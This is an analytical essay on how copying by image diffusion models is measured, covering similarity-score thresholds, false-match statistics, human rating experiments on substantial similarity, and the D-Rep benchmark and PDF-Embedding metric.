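Somepalli and colleagues generated an image from each of 9,000 captions in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then searched 12 million training images for the closest matches. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.9%, had a similarity score above the threshold of 0.5. The researchers chose their examples of copying from this group and reported "a significant amount of copying" above the threshold. They said that how similar an image must be to count as replication is subjective, and left readers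 to draw their own conclusions.

They also examined a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found no score above 0.65. The highest-scoring pairs were very similar but included no exact copies, and the researchers suggested that some categories contain little variety. Theatre curtains, for example, look much alike. Some of these pairs probably scored above 0.5, in which case the threshold would have flagged similar images that weren't exact copies.

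Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a much narrower definition based on pixels:

d(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n )

Here n is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, so the distance between an all-black and an all-white image is 1. The researchers generated 175 million images from 350,000 captions whose pictures occurred many times in the training data. They looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same image, and found 94 images within a distance of 0.15 of a training image. They then inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked images by eye and found 13 near-copies outside that threshold.

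Pixel distance worked badly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures. Even with a very strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. Nasr and colleagues therefore divided each distance by half the average distance to the 50 nearest training images. If a generated sky is 0.06 from its nearest training image and the 50 nearest average 0.07, its adjusted distance is 0.06/0.035, or 1.7. If a generated car is 0.07 from its nearest training image and the 50 nearest average 0.20, its adjusted distance is 0.07/0.10, or 0.7. The car is now the closer match because it is much closer to one training image than to its other near neighbours.

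The correction found 1,280 memorised images but does not fully solve the problem. *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham et al., 2025) applied it to 5,000 generated images and found that the ten strongest matches were mostly blurry pictures of nearly one colour, with no distinctive detail from the training set.

In a second study, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) examined how often ordinary users get copies. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 100,000 user-written prompts, then used SSCD to search about 400 million training images for matches. Around 1,200 outputs, or 1.2%, had a match scoring above 0.5, which the researchers took as a sign that they "may be duplicates".

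The researchers show false matches between images with simple textures, images with similar styles, and animated pictures. They suggest that SSCD has trouble with animated pictures because its training images were mostly real photographs. They also thought the search had missed some copies, so 1.2% could be too high or too low. It is not comparable with the 1.9% from 2022 because the two studies differed in the prompts, the version of Stable Diffusion and the number of pictures searched.

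### The same score with different meanings

Later papers differ on what a given SSCD score means. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports scores of around 0.5 in a test with training images repeated up to 100 times and, citing earlier work, interprets them as a sign that memorisation is unlikely. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) counts a prompt as memorised if at least one of its 20 generated images scores above 0.7 against the training image paired with it. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) classifies images scoring above 0.9 as memorised and those below 0.5 as generalised.

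Leaving out images that score between 0.5 and 0.9 makes sense for researchers who want to study two clearly different groups. But a filter has to classify those images too, and a method that separates the extremes well may do much worse in the middle.

Some of the variation comes from what the images show. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025) trained generators on pictures of five-day-old human embryos. These pictures look alike to an outsider and get high SSCD scores even when they show different embryos. The researchers set the threshold at 0.85, above the 0.6 from earlier work on varied images. They chose it by editing real pictures to see how the scores changed and by comparing generated images at various scores with their nearest real ones.

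Setting the threshold from edited photographs is more careful than reusing an existing one, but a redrawn copy may score lower than an edited one. The higher threshold also makes partial copies easier to miss. The researchers checked only 50 images for each model and setting. Even if they had found no copies, a true copying rate of nearly 6% would have been consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level.

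*ScoreDial* (2026), a paper on controlling the appearance of generated images, scores each generated image against its closest training image. It then compares that score with the scores training images get against their own nearest neighbours, instead of applying a fixed threshold. For tyres, the training images average 0.87 and the closest generated image scores 0.69, lower than about 85% of the training images. For interiors, the training images average 0.28 and the closest generated image scores 0.32, higher than 74% of them. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag the tyre but not the interior, although the interior's score is higher relative to training images of the same subject.

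This baseline can hide copying when the training set contains duplicates. The tyre pictures include some mirror images of one another, which raises their scores. If a training set contains many duplicates, its images score close to 1 against their neighbours, so an exact copy by the generator looks normal. A fairer comparison uses pictures that the generator has never seen. *The Null Is the Hard Part* describes a generator whose images were unusually close to the training set but just as close to real images left out of it, so their closeness to the training set was not evidence of copying.

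The scores may not even come from the same network. SSCD has seven versions, trained on different pictures and edits. Somepalli and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet in their first study, while *ScoreDial* uses the recommended default and *Broken Memories* (2026), a paper on reducing memorisation, uses the largest. A threshold of 0.5 for one version is not necessarily equivalent to 0.5 for another.

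Not every paper reports the share of images that score above a threshold. Somepalli and colleagues in 2023 also reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which the top 5% of images exceed. Kriplani and colleagues point out that this number can stay the same while copying falls. If 4% of a generator's images are copies, they may all score above the 95th percentile, and eliminating half of them can leave the percentile almost unchanged. Kriplani and colleagues recommend reporting counts at several thresholds, which also shows readers how much a conclusion depends on the threshold chosen.

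### What a person can establish by looking

If researchers look at a high-scoring pair and see the same sofa, with the same folds and shadows, they have good evidence that the generator reproduced a training image. The threshold hardly matters to this evidence, since it only helped them find the pair. The early studies therefore show convincingly that Stable Diffusion sometimes copies.

*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) uses scores only to choose which images people inspect. It generated 200,000 images and ranked them by SSCD and adjusted pixel distance. People then inspected the top candidates and identified 126 memorised images. Pizzi and colleagues had a similar role in mind for SSCD, but with a second method checking the candidates instead of people.

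To estimate a copying rate, researchers need to know what share of the flagged pairs are copies and how many copies scored below the threshold. They can estimate the share by labelling a random sample of the flagged pairs, but not by choosing the most striking examples. Copies below the threshold are harder to count because there are so many images to look through.

In the 2023 study, about 98,800 images scored 0.5 or less. If 0.6% of these were copies, that would be nearly 600 missed copies, about half the number of images flagged. But a person who checked 100 of the low-scoring images at random would have a 55% chance of seeing no copies. Looking at a few dozen pairs around a threshold can show that it is a sensible place to start, but can't measure error rates this small.

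### Larger collections and false matches

The rate of false matches also depends on how many pictures the program searches. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is p, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one in a collection of N pictures is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p is one in ten billion. With 400 million pictures, N times p is 0.04, and by the formula 3.9% of entirely original images would be flagged. The table uses the same error rate for other collections.

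| Pictures searched | Example | Original images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | A set of known memorised images | 0.000005% |
| 12 million | The search in the 2022 study | 0.12% |
| 400 million | The search in the 2023 study | 3.9% |
| 2 billion | Roughly the whole of Stable Diffusion's initial training set | 18% |

The first row matches the set-up in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026), a paper on reducing memorisation that scores each image generated from a memorised prompt against 500 known references. At the same threshold, this test should produce far fewer accidental matches than a search of the full training set, but it will miss any copy of a picture outside the 500. Somepalli and colleagues had this problem in 2022, when Stable Diffusion reproduced *The Scream* but the painting was not among the 12 million images they searched.

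Nobody knows the real value of p for the 2023 search. It could be much lower than one in ten billion, but a rate of about three in a hundred billion would produce all of the 1.2% without any copying. Some of the examples in the paper are plainly copies, so false matches can't explain the whole 1.2%, but they could still make up a substantial share of it.

The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, which is a simplification. If a training set contains thousands of plain blue skies, a generated sky may match all of them, while a generated street matches nothing. The false matches are then concentrated in fewer generated images, so the formula overstates the share of originals flagged. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) notes that N times p is an upper limit on the chance of a false match even when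 the comparisons are not independent. In the example, that limit is 4%.

Their own benchmark shows how demanding such rates are. They set thresholds using images known to have no match in a collection of about 99,000 pictures, mostly product photographs, and aimed for one false match in ten million comparisons. At that rate, the best copy detectors, including SSCD, found up to 75.5% of edited copies. Most of the false matches came from products that looked nearly the same. At the same error rate per comparison, a search of 400 million pictures would return an average of 40 false matches for each original image. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but also miss more copies.

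### From the flagged rate to the copying rate

If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct for them. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of real copies that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of original images that it correctly leaves alone. Let f be the share of images flagged and t the true share of copies. The flagged images are the copies that the detector catches plus the originals that it flags by mistake:

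f = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with t gives:

t = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 2023 study, f was 0.012. Assume that SSCD catches 60% of copies at a threshold of 0.5. If specificity is 99%, the true rate is 0.002/0.59, or about 0.3%. If it is 99.9%, the true rate is 0.011/0.599, or about 1.8%. For 100,000 images, the two cases look like this:

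| Specificity | Originals flagged | Copies flagged | Copies missed | True copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 997 | 203 | 136 | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 98 | 1,102 | 735 | 1.8% |

Both cases produce 1,200 flagged images, so the published figure can't be used to tell them apart. It overstates copying by a factor of more than three in the first case and understates it in the second. With a specificity of 98.8%, the formula gives a true rate of zero. Any lower specificity gives a negative rate, which means the assumed specificity is too low to fit the data.

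Sensitivity affects the estimate less than specificity does. Raising sensitivity from 60% to 90% lowers the second estimate from 1.8% to 1.2%, while the change in specificity raised the estimate more than fivefold. When copies are rare, even a small error rate among the originals produces many false positives relative to the number of copies.

At 99% specificity, only 17% of the flagged images are copies, compared with 92% at 99.9%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of evidence about generated media, argues that a threshold is meaningful only in relation to the action it triggers. A list that is 17% copies is quite useful to someone who plans to check every entry, but it would be poor grounds for accusing a user of copying or telling a court how often a generator infringes.

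Specificity here refers to a search of the whole collection, so it has to be measured again if the collection grows. One way to measure it would be to search the training set for photographs taken after the set was compiled, so any match would be false. Searching for 10,000 of them would be enough to distinguish a specificity of 99%, which would produce about 100 false matches, from one of 99.9%, which would produce about 10. The estimate might still be too high for generated images, which could have more of the simple textures that SSCD confuses. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires generated images that people have identified as copies without using the score to find them.

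## How steady human judgements of copying are

To find out how many copies a detector misses, researchers need people to say which images are copies. This works only if the answers would be much the same from other people, or from the same people given different background information. Several experiments on copyright have tested the effect of background information by changing it while keeping the pictures the same.

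### Background information and similarity ratings

American jurors are legally supposed to decide whether two works are substantially similar by comparing only the works. By then, they have usually heard how the defendant worked and how much effort the plaintiff put into the original. Balganesh and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether people can ignore this information.

In the first experiment, 152 people rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. The instructions told everyone to judge the works as wholes, to rely entirely on comparing them, and to assume that the work on the left came first. One group also read that the creator of the work on the right had not known about the earlier one, while the other read that the creator had copied it. The average rating was 4.28 among people told there was no knowledge of the earlier work and 4.61 among those told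 it was copied. If the information had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 1% of such experiments (p = 0.009).

| Image pair | Told "independent" | Told "copied" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Gothic | 4.84 | 4.83 | −0.01 |
| Father | 4.69 | 5.03 | 0.34 |
| Accordion | 4.10 | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Pen Grid | 4.45 | 4.71 | 0.26 |
| New Yorker | 3.64 | 3.85 | 0.21 |
| Rug 1 | 3.92 | 4.15 | 0.23 |
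| Rug 2 | 4.08 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| Rug 3 | 3.51 | 4.20 | 0.69 |

Seven of the eight pairs moved in the same direction, but Rug 2 and Rug 3 account for nearly half of the total shift. They are also the only pairs with individually significant differences, and without them p rises to 0.068. The journal refused to print all the images because of legal advice about copyright, so readers of the article can't easily see how these two pairs differ from the others.

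The information changed the level of the ratings more than their order. Across the eight pairs, the two groups' average ratings correlate at 0.89, so a metric would probably correlate about as well with one group as with the other. A cut-off is more sensitive to the information. If every pair with an average above 4.5 counted as a copy, there would be two copies in the "independent" group and four in the "copied" group.

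In the second experiment, 493 people each rated a single pair of photographs from 1 to 10. All read that the photograph on the right was a copy and that a court could make the copier pay damages. Some then read that the original photographer had spent about two months designing and setting up the shot, while others read that it had taken about ten minutes. The average rating was 7.21 in the two-month group and 6.71 in the ten-minute group (p = 0.030). In the two-month group, 28.7% chose 9 or 10, compared with 20.1% in the ten-minute group. US copyright law does not reward hard work as such, so this information should have made no difference.

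The remaining participants read either that sales of the original had fallen by more than 60% since the copy appeared or that they had not changed. Ratings did not differ between these two groups. But the researchers dropped the sales conditions after seeing the first results, so only 141 people read about sales, compared with 352 who read about labour. With 141 people, even an effect as large as that of labour would probably not have reached significance. Changing the plan partway through also makes the p value of 0.030 for labour less convincing.

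Balganesh and colleagues offer two explanations, attention and motive. People who believe one picture is a copy may look for similarities and pay less attention to differences. They may also disapprove of copying, especially if the original took a lot of work, and give a higher rating because they want the copier held responsible. Attention fits the first experiment well, since nobody there had been told the ratings had consequences, but it does not explain the second, where everyone knew the photograph was a copy.

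The effects are modest, and they come from people who spent a few minutes on a survey. Jurors at trial would see much more evidence, which could outweigh a single fact about labour. The researchers think their estimates may be conservative, though, because the surveys were neutral in tone and had no sympathetic artist or greedy copier. They deliberately chose pairs with a mix of similarities and differences, and ratings of near-exact reproductions would probably shift much less.

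### When the copier is a machine

In *AI Artists on the Stand*, Avery and Schuster (2025) tested whether it matters who made the accused picture. Their 397 American participants read about a company that wanted marketing images "in the style of" a painter called Jessica Cassatt. In one version the company hired a freelance designer, and in the other it used an AI art generator. Cassatt sued in both. Both groups saw the same pictures, but for half of the participants the researchers swapped which picture was the original and which was the accused work. They also told everyone that copyright does not protect style.

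Participants then rated their agreement that the works were substantially similar, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The average was 3.32 for the AI version and 2.60 for the human one. People in the AI group were also more willing to find infringement if they were on the jury (3.20 compared with 2.35 on average). Three months later, the researchers repeated the study with new participants and a small business instead of a large company. The averages for substantial similarity were 2.92 and 2.29, so the gap was nearly as large, although both groups now leaned towards disagreement.

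Participants also rated how much the new picture resembled the original. The averages were 4.10 for AI and 3.81 for the human designer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Believing that a machine made the picture therefore seems to have affected the legal judgement more than how similar the pictures looked. Motive is a plausible reason, since participants also thought the company's use of the AI picture was less fair. But some may have assumed that a generator was more likely than a designer to reuse parts of Cassatt's paintings. That could be a sensible guess about whether copying took place, but it doesn't affect how similar the two pictures are.

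*The AI Penalty* (Lee and Moshirnia, 2024) found a similar effect in a simulated lawsuit. People were significantly more likely to judge the same visual work infringing when told it was AI-generated, and less likely to accept it as fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Two research teams have now found this bias, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one scenario. The University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025) says the public also assigns more blame to AI in other intellectual property disputes.

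Jurors also get information from the plaintiff's lawyers, who point out the alleged similarities. Lee and Moshirnia, in *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, describe an experiment on whether people find substantial similarity more often after someone lists the similarities for them. They expect this effect but give no results. If they are right, a labelling tool that draws boxes around matching regions could have the same effect on raters.

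A third team found that background information hardly mattered. In *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, Kamper, Lin and Holyoak (2025) showed 235 students digital artworks alongside later versions by the same artist, which were identical, slightly changed in colour or contrast, or heavily reworked by hand. The students rated how "transformative" the later versions were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were 1.05, 1.95 and 3.66 respectively. The degree of modification accounted for 81% of the variance in the ratings. Whether the artist was said to have drawn the first version or produced it with AI made no significant difference.

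In a second study, 119 students also read that the first version had taken less than one hour, 10 hours or 100 hours. The stated time did not significantly affect how transformative the later version seemed, or how much they thought its "essence" had changed. It did slightly affect ratings of creativity, which were lowest when the stated time was 100 hours.

These results suggest that people can see how much a picture has changed, but they don't contradict the copyright experiments. The students rated change rather than copying, and the artist was reworking his own picture, so there was no wrongdoer to punish. AI helped make the source, whereas in Avery and Schuster's study it made the accused work. The versions also ranged from identical to heavily reworked, so the size of the change was bound to dominate the ratings. Together, the experiments suggest that context matters most when a pair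 is neither obviously the same nor obviously different and someone could be blamed.

### Noise, context and meaning

Two people may rate the same pair differently because one was careless, because they had different information, or because they mean different things by copying. These problems need different remedies. It helps to write the rating that person i gives to pair j as a sum:

rᵢⱼ = sⱼ + c + mᵢ + eᵢⱼ

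Here sⱼ is the average rating pair j would get from people who knew only what they should, and c is the shift caused by other information that all the raters share. mᵢ reflects how far rater i's idea of copying differs from the average, and eᵢⱼ is noise, such as a slip or a change of mood.

Averaging over more raters reduces random error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent raters has a typical random error of σ/√n. In Avery and Schuster's first study, σ was about 1.8, much larger than the 0.72 by which attribution to AI shifted the average rating. With seven raters the random error falls to 0.68, slightly smaller than the shift, and with 100 it falls to 0.18. But if the ratings of the human designer's picture are the baseline, the error from context stays at 0.72 however many people take part.

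A validation study therefore needs several raters per pair, but adding more raters does not remove the effect of context. If all the raters know that a generator made one of the pictures, they may all give higher ratings. The human ceiling, which is based on how well raters agree with each other, would then look the same as before, so high agreement would not reveal the effect.

Researchers can limit the effect of context by not telling raters which picture came from a generator, whether the other was in its training data, or what score a metric gave the pair. They can also mix in unrelated pictures and pictures that look alike without copying, so that raters don't expect every pair to be a copy. Researchers can still tell raters which picture came first, as Balganesh and colleagues told both of their groups. Raters can then judge how much of the earlier picture appears in the later one without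 learning whether anybody copied it.

Blinding is imperfect because some raters will recognise a generated picture by its look. Researchers could ask raters afterwards which pictures they thought were generated, then check whether those guesses are related to the ratings. Blind raters are the wrong choice for a study that tries to predict actual verdicts, because it needs people who know what jurors would know, including the things jurors are supposed to ignore.

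Differences in meaning are harder to deal with because nobody has necessarily made a mistake. For example, Kat Von D traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis for a tattoo, according to Haug Partners' *Intrinsic Test Called into Question as Ninth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict*, yet the jury in the copyright case decided that the tattoo was not similar enough to the photograph in "total concept and feel". One of the appeal judges, Anthony Johnstone, wrote that it was "an understatement" to call the tattoo substantially similar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*. The same jury did find substantial similarity in pictures of the tattooing process, because these contained a reproduction of the photograph itself (Naraghi, *When Substantial Similarity Becomes Subjective*).

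Perhaps the jurors required something close to a reproduction, while the judge gave more weight to the particular expression Von D had taken. Asking a hundred more jurors would show how common each view is, but not which one a metric should match.

The Ninth Circuit may change the standard. In June 2026 it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and vacated the ruling that had upheld the verdict (Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*). Sedlik's lawyer then urged the panel to abolish the intrinsic test, which relies on jurors' subjective response (Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*). Both judges who wrote separately in January had wanted a more objective standard that appeal courts could review.

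On the other side, the Motion Picture Association, whose members both bring and defend copyright suits, asked the court to keep the test, which the court has used for nearly 50 years. Its brief, *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), takes no position on the tattoo. The judges had complained, among other things, that the test treats plaintiffs and defendants unequally. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) explains that defendants can often get an appeal court to review the objective part, while plaintiffs have almost no recourse once a jury finds no intrinsic similarity.

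Lay people as a group may also differ from the law. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) suggest that intellectual property may be the area where law departs furthest from moral intuition, and link people's expectations to fairness about reputation. Someone with that view might care mostly about whether the original artist got credit, which a pair of images doesn't show. Bartholomew, in *Copyright and the Brain*, objects that the legal test treats aesthetic reactions as uniform when they vary with the audience and the medium. Computer scientists also study copying as memorisation. Haviv (2026) notes that the relationship between memorisation and copying in the legal sense remains unclear, even though some courts have relied heavily on technical research.

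Studies should state the question they ask and choose raters to fit it. The wording of the question can affect ratings more than context. In Avery and Schuster's first study, people who thought a human had made the second picture gave it an average of 3.81 for resemblance but 2.60 for substantial similarity. That difference of 1.21 is larger than the 0.72 difference between the AI and human versions. Asking whether the second picture contains recognisable material from the first would probably produce different answers again. If a study includes both artists and lay people, it should report their ratings separately, since a combined average may not describe either group.

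Researchers should also report how much raters disagreed. Suppose ten people rate a pair of lighthouse images from 0 to 5, and five choose 0 and five choose 5. A second pair gets five ratings of 2 and five of 3. Both pairs average 2.5, but raters disagree sharply about the first, while everyone sees a mild resemblance in the second. A metric that gives both pairs a middling score matches the averages but doesn't reflect this difference in agreement.

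Experiments can make a standard more precise if researchers first decide whose perception they want to measure. *"Looks Alike" but "Feels Different"?*, a preprint about design patents, uses psychophysical methods to turn the law's "ordinary observer" into a model with measured thresholds. Its images show vases, so the thresholds can't be assumed to hold for photographs or film characters.

### Whether consistency makes a metric a better judge

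A similarity metric does not use most of the information that swayed people in these experiments. It gives a pair the same score whether a designer or a machine made the second picture, and whether the original took ten minutes or two months. The law requires jurors to ignore these facts when they compare two works, so the metric has an advantage here. Its mistakes are also easier to study, since anyone with the program can test it on thousands of pairs, while jurors rarely explain their verdicts.

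A metric can be consistently wrong. SSCD gives high scores to images of different embryos, and running it again gives the same scores. People's random errors partly cancel out when their judgements are combined. If eleven raters each judge a pair correctly 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time. Context weakens this advantage, because information that misleads one rater is likely to mislead the others in the same way.

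Music copyright cases allow a rough comparison between people and algorithms. *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) compared both with court decisions. The 51 participants matched the courts in up to 83% of cases when they heard the full recordings, and the best algorithm matched them in 75%. Always answering "no infringement" would have matched 55%. The gap between people and the best algorithm is about three cases, so it is weak evidence that people are better. In the team's earlier study of 17 cases, the algorithms did better, matching about 70% of decisions compared with 50–60% for people. Although the algorithms are perfectly consistent, these results do not show a clear lead over a small group of listeners.

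Court decisions are also an imperfect standard. Yuan and colleagues warn that the decisions may contain errors and that the available cases are a selective sample. In two of the 40 cases, the melodies were remarkably similar, but the defendants won because they were very unlikely to have known the earlier song. A program that compares only the music may correctly detect the similarity in such a case and still be scored as wrong.

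The same researchers describe an experiment by Lund (2011) in which lay listeners judged identical pairs of melodies differently when the tempo or instruments changed. Metrics have a similar weakness. Their scores don't depend on who made a picture, but other things that should not matter can still affect them. The LPIPS score, for example, changes a lot when a copied tower moves across the frame, although most people would still recognise the tower.

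A metric can learn a bias that comes from what raters know about the images, even if it receives only the images themselves. Suppose raters know which pictures a generator made and give those pairs higher ratings. A network trained on these ratings could learn to give higher scores to pairs with the typical look of generated images, and it would do so consistently. It would look accurate when compared with other raters who had the same information, but a comparison with raters who don't know which pictures were generated could expose the bias.

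Ignoring context is also a mistake if the question is whether copying took place, because the answer depends partly on whether the model had access to the original. If the lighthouse photograph was not in the training data, its resemblance to the output can't be memorisation, however high the similarity score.

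## How well metrics match people on pairs labelled for copying

Most tests of perceptual metrics use people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third, and most tests of copy-detection descriptors use edited photographs. Neither measures whether a metric agrees with people about copying by a generator. *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for that purpose, D-Rep, in which people labelled 40,000 pairs of real and generated images. SSCD's scores match these labels less well than those of several networks not trained to detect copying.

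### Choosing and labelling the pairs

The researchers chose the pairs by their text. They took 1.8 million prompts users had written for image generators and the titles of 12 million pictures from LAION-Aesthetics, a large web collection. They turned the prompts and titles into embeddings and kept the 40,000 closest matches. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then made a picture from each prompt, and the researchers paired it with the real picture whose title matched. For example, the picture generated from the prompt "lighthouse in a storm" would be paired with a photograph that had nearly the same title.

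Ten trained professional labellers each received 4,000 pairs and rated each pair's replication level from 0 to 5. When a labeller was confident about a pair, that rating was final. Pairs the labeller was unsure about, about 600 per labeller, went to a vote, so roughly 34,000 of the 40,000 pairs have a label from only one person.

| Replication level | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 (no replication) | 15.92% |
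| 1 | 15.90% |
| 2 | 18.09% |
| 3 | 25.54% |
| 4 | 17.61% |
| 5 (total replication) | 6.94% |

### Resemblance or copying

Two pictures with almost the same description will often look alike even if neither was copied from the other. Wang and colleagues say they broadly follow the definition of replication used by Somepalli and colleagues, which requires an object that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes. But 84% of the pairs in D-Rep are at level 1 or above. Stable Diffusion is unlikely to have reproduced an identical object in that many pairs matched only by the wording of their descriptions, so the lower levels probably indicate looser resemblance.

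A high level doesn't show where the resemblance came from either, since a shared source or a detailed prompt could also explain it. D-Rep can miss copying too, because the real picture in a pair may not be the generated picture's closest match. If Stable Diffusion copied a different lighthouse photograph, the labeller never saw that photograph and may have chosen level 0.

The labels can still be used to test metrics because they record how much of one picture people see in another, which is close to what a metric should measure. They are much weaker evidence of how often a generator copies.

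Other kinds of annotators might give different labels. In *MCID*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) had legal experts annotate a benchmark that covers infringement of content, style, structure and intellectual property. Judging infringement is closer to what a court does, although copyright doesn't protect style as such.

### The unknown human ceiling

Wang and colleagues do not report how often two labellers agree on the same pair. In their example of a vote on a doubtful pair, three people choose level 2, five choose level 3 and two choose level 4. Level 3 wins, but two voters drawn at random would agree only 31% of the time. Agreement on the other 85% of pairs is probably higher, since a labeller felt sure about each of them, though a second labeller might have been sure of a different answer.

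This matters because noisy labels limit how well any metric can correlate with them. If ρ is the correlation between two labellers who rate the same pairs, and their errors are independent, the highest correlation a metric can expect with one person's labels is:

r_max = √ρ

If ρ were 0.5, a metric that perfectly predicted the average rating of a large group would still correlate at only 0.71 with the labels. The paper's best result on D-Rep so far is 0.563, which implies that ρ is at least 0.32. The highest achievable correlation could therefore be anywhere from 0.563 to nearly 1, so the best metric could be close to that limit or far below it. Having a second labeller rate a few hundred of the pairs would resolve most of this uncertainty.

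### Correlations with the labels

Wang and colleagues kept 4,000 pairs for testing and compared 20 publicly available models with the labels. The table shows some of their results and those for PDF-Embedding, the metric they trained on the other 36,000 pairs. Their second measure is relative deviation, where lower is better.

| Metric | What its developers trained it for | Correlation with labels | Relative deviation |
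|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | Matching edited copies | 29.1% | 62.3% |
| BoT | Matching edited copies | 35.6% | 53.8% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Recognising objects | 37.5% | 34.5% |
| DINOv2 | General image features, without labels | 39.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4V | Answering questions about text and images | 47.3% | 38.7% |
| PDF-Embedding | Predicting D-Rep's levels | 56.3% | 25.6% |

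The paper gives no error bars. With 4,000 pairs, sampling error alone should be about three percentage points either way for SSCD and two for PDF-Embedding, so the gap between SSCD and CLIP is unlikely to be due to chance. The squared correlations show that a straight-line fit accounts for 8% of the variation in the labels for SSCD and 32% for PDF-Embedding, so even the best metric leaves most of the variation unexplained.

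ResNet-50, an ordinary object recogniser, beat every copy-detection descriptor in the comparison. This makes sense if the labels partly measure whether two pictures show the same sort of thing, rather than only whether material was reused.

GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, had the highest correlation of the 20 publicly available models, although its relative deviation was worse than that of CLIP, ResNet-50 or DINOv2. Wang and colleagues asked it to rate similarity from 0 to 1 and told it which picture a diffusion model had generated. They did not ask about replication, so a different question might have given a different result.

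### Relative deviation

Because correlation ignores the scale of the scores, Wang and colleagues also measured how far the predictions were from the labels:

RD = (1/n) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / max(5 − yᵢ, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label for pair i, ŷᵢ is the predicted level and n is the number of pairs. The denominator is the largest possible error for that label. If the label is 3, the worst possible prediction is 0, which counts as 3/3, or 1. If the label is 5, a prediction of 2 is also three levels too low, but the largest possible error is 5, so it counts as 3/5, or 0.6.

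The researchers multiplied the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings by five to get a predicted level. SSCD gives most pairs in D-Rep a similarity near zero, so its predicted levels are mostly near zero too. Given the shares in the first table, always predicting level 0 would produce a relative deviation of 66.1%, not much worse than SSCD's 62.3%.

A program that always answered 3 would do much better, at 30.7%. If the test pairs have about the same mix of levels as the full dataset, it would beat all 20 publicly available models, including DINOv2 and GPT-4V, and only metrics trained on D-Rep would do better.

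That reflects the scale more than what the models can detect. Nobody designed SSCD or CLIP so that a similarity of 0.6 would mean level 3. A fairer comparison would use the training pairs to fit a conversion from each metric's scores to levels, then measure the deviation on the test pairs. Without that fitting, correlation is the more useful of the two measures.

### PDF-Embedding

PDF-Embedding represents an image by six lists of numbers, one for each replication level from 0 to 5, whereas most embeddings use a single list. To compare two images, it computes the cosine similarity between their lists for each level, then predicts the level with the highest similarity.

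In training, Wang and colleagues did not treat a label as simply right and all the others as wrong. They turned each label into a set of probabilities that peaks at the chosen level and falls away on both sides (the name stands for probability density function). For a pair at level 3, one version of the target for levels 0 to 5 would be roughly 0.09, 0.14, 0.19, 0.24, 0.19 and 0.14. The loss compares this target, g, with the network's six scores, h:

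L = Σₓ g(x) log( g(x) / h(x) )

The sum runs over the six levels, and the loss is zero when the scores match the target. Predicting level 4 for this pair gives a lower loss than predicting level 0. This suits the labels, because a second person might well have chosen a level one higher or lower.

The shape of the target made a large difference. When the researchers trained the same kind of network with a target of 1 for the chosen level and 0 for the rest, the correlation was 37.6%, about the same as ResNet-50 without any training on D-Rep. A network trained directly to increase the correlation reached 54.4%, close to PDF-Embedding's 56.3%. However, its relative deviation was 40.1%, compared with 25.6% for PDF-Embedding.

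PDF-Embedding has an advantage over the other metrics because its training and test pairs came from the same generator, were chosen the same way and were labelled by the same ten people. It could therefore have learned the labellers' habits as well as what replication looks like. Its lead over DINOv2 would probably shrink on pairs from a different source. The code page for *PDF-Embedding* warns that the model can give false positives and false negatives and is not ready for commercial use.

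Wang and colleagues nevertheless used it to estimate how often six other generators copy. They searched the 12 million LAION-Aesthetics pictures for matches and counted levels 4 and 5 as replication. The estimated rates ranged from 10.91% for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, to 20.21% for Midjourney. Published rates for Stable Diffusion, measured using SSCD with a threshold of 0.5, were between 1% and 2%.

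The higher rates may include real copies that SSCD misses, but they also depend on how often PDF-Embedding wrongly matches unrelated pictures. Suppose it gives level 4 or 5 to one unrelated pair in 100 million. If the comparisons are independent, a search of 12 million pictures would then flag about 11% of original images, the same share it flagged for SDXL. D-Rep's test on 4,000 pairs is too small to detect errors that rare.

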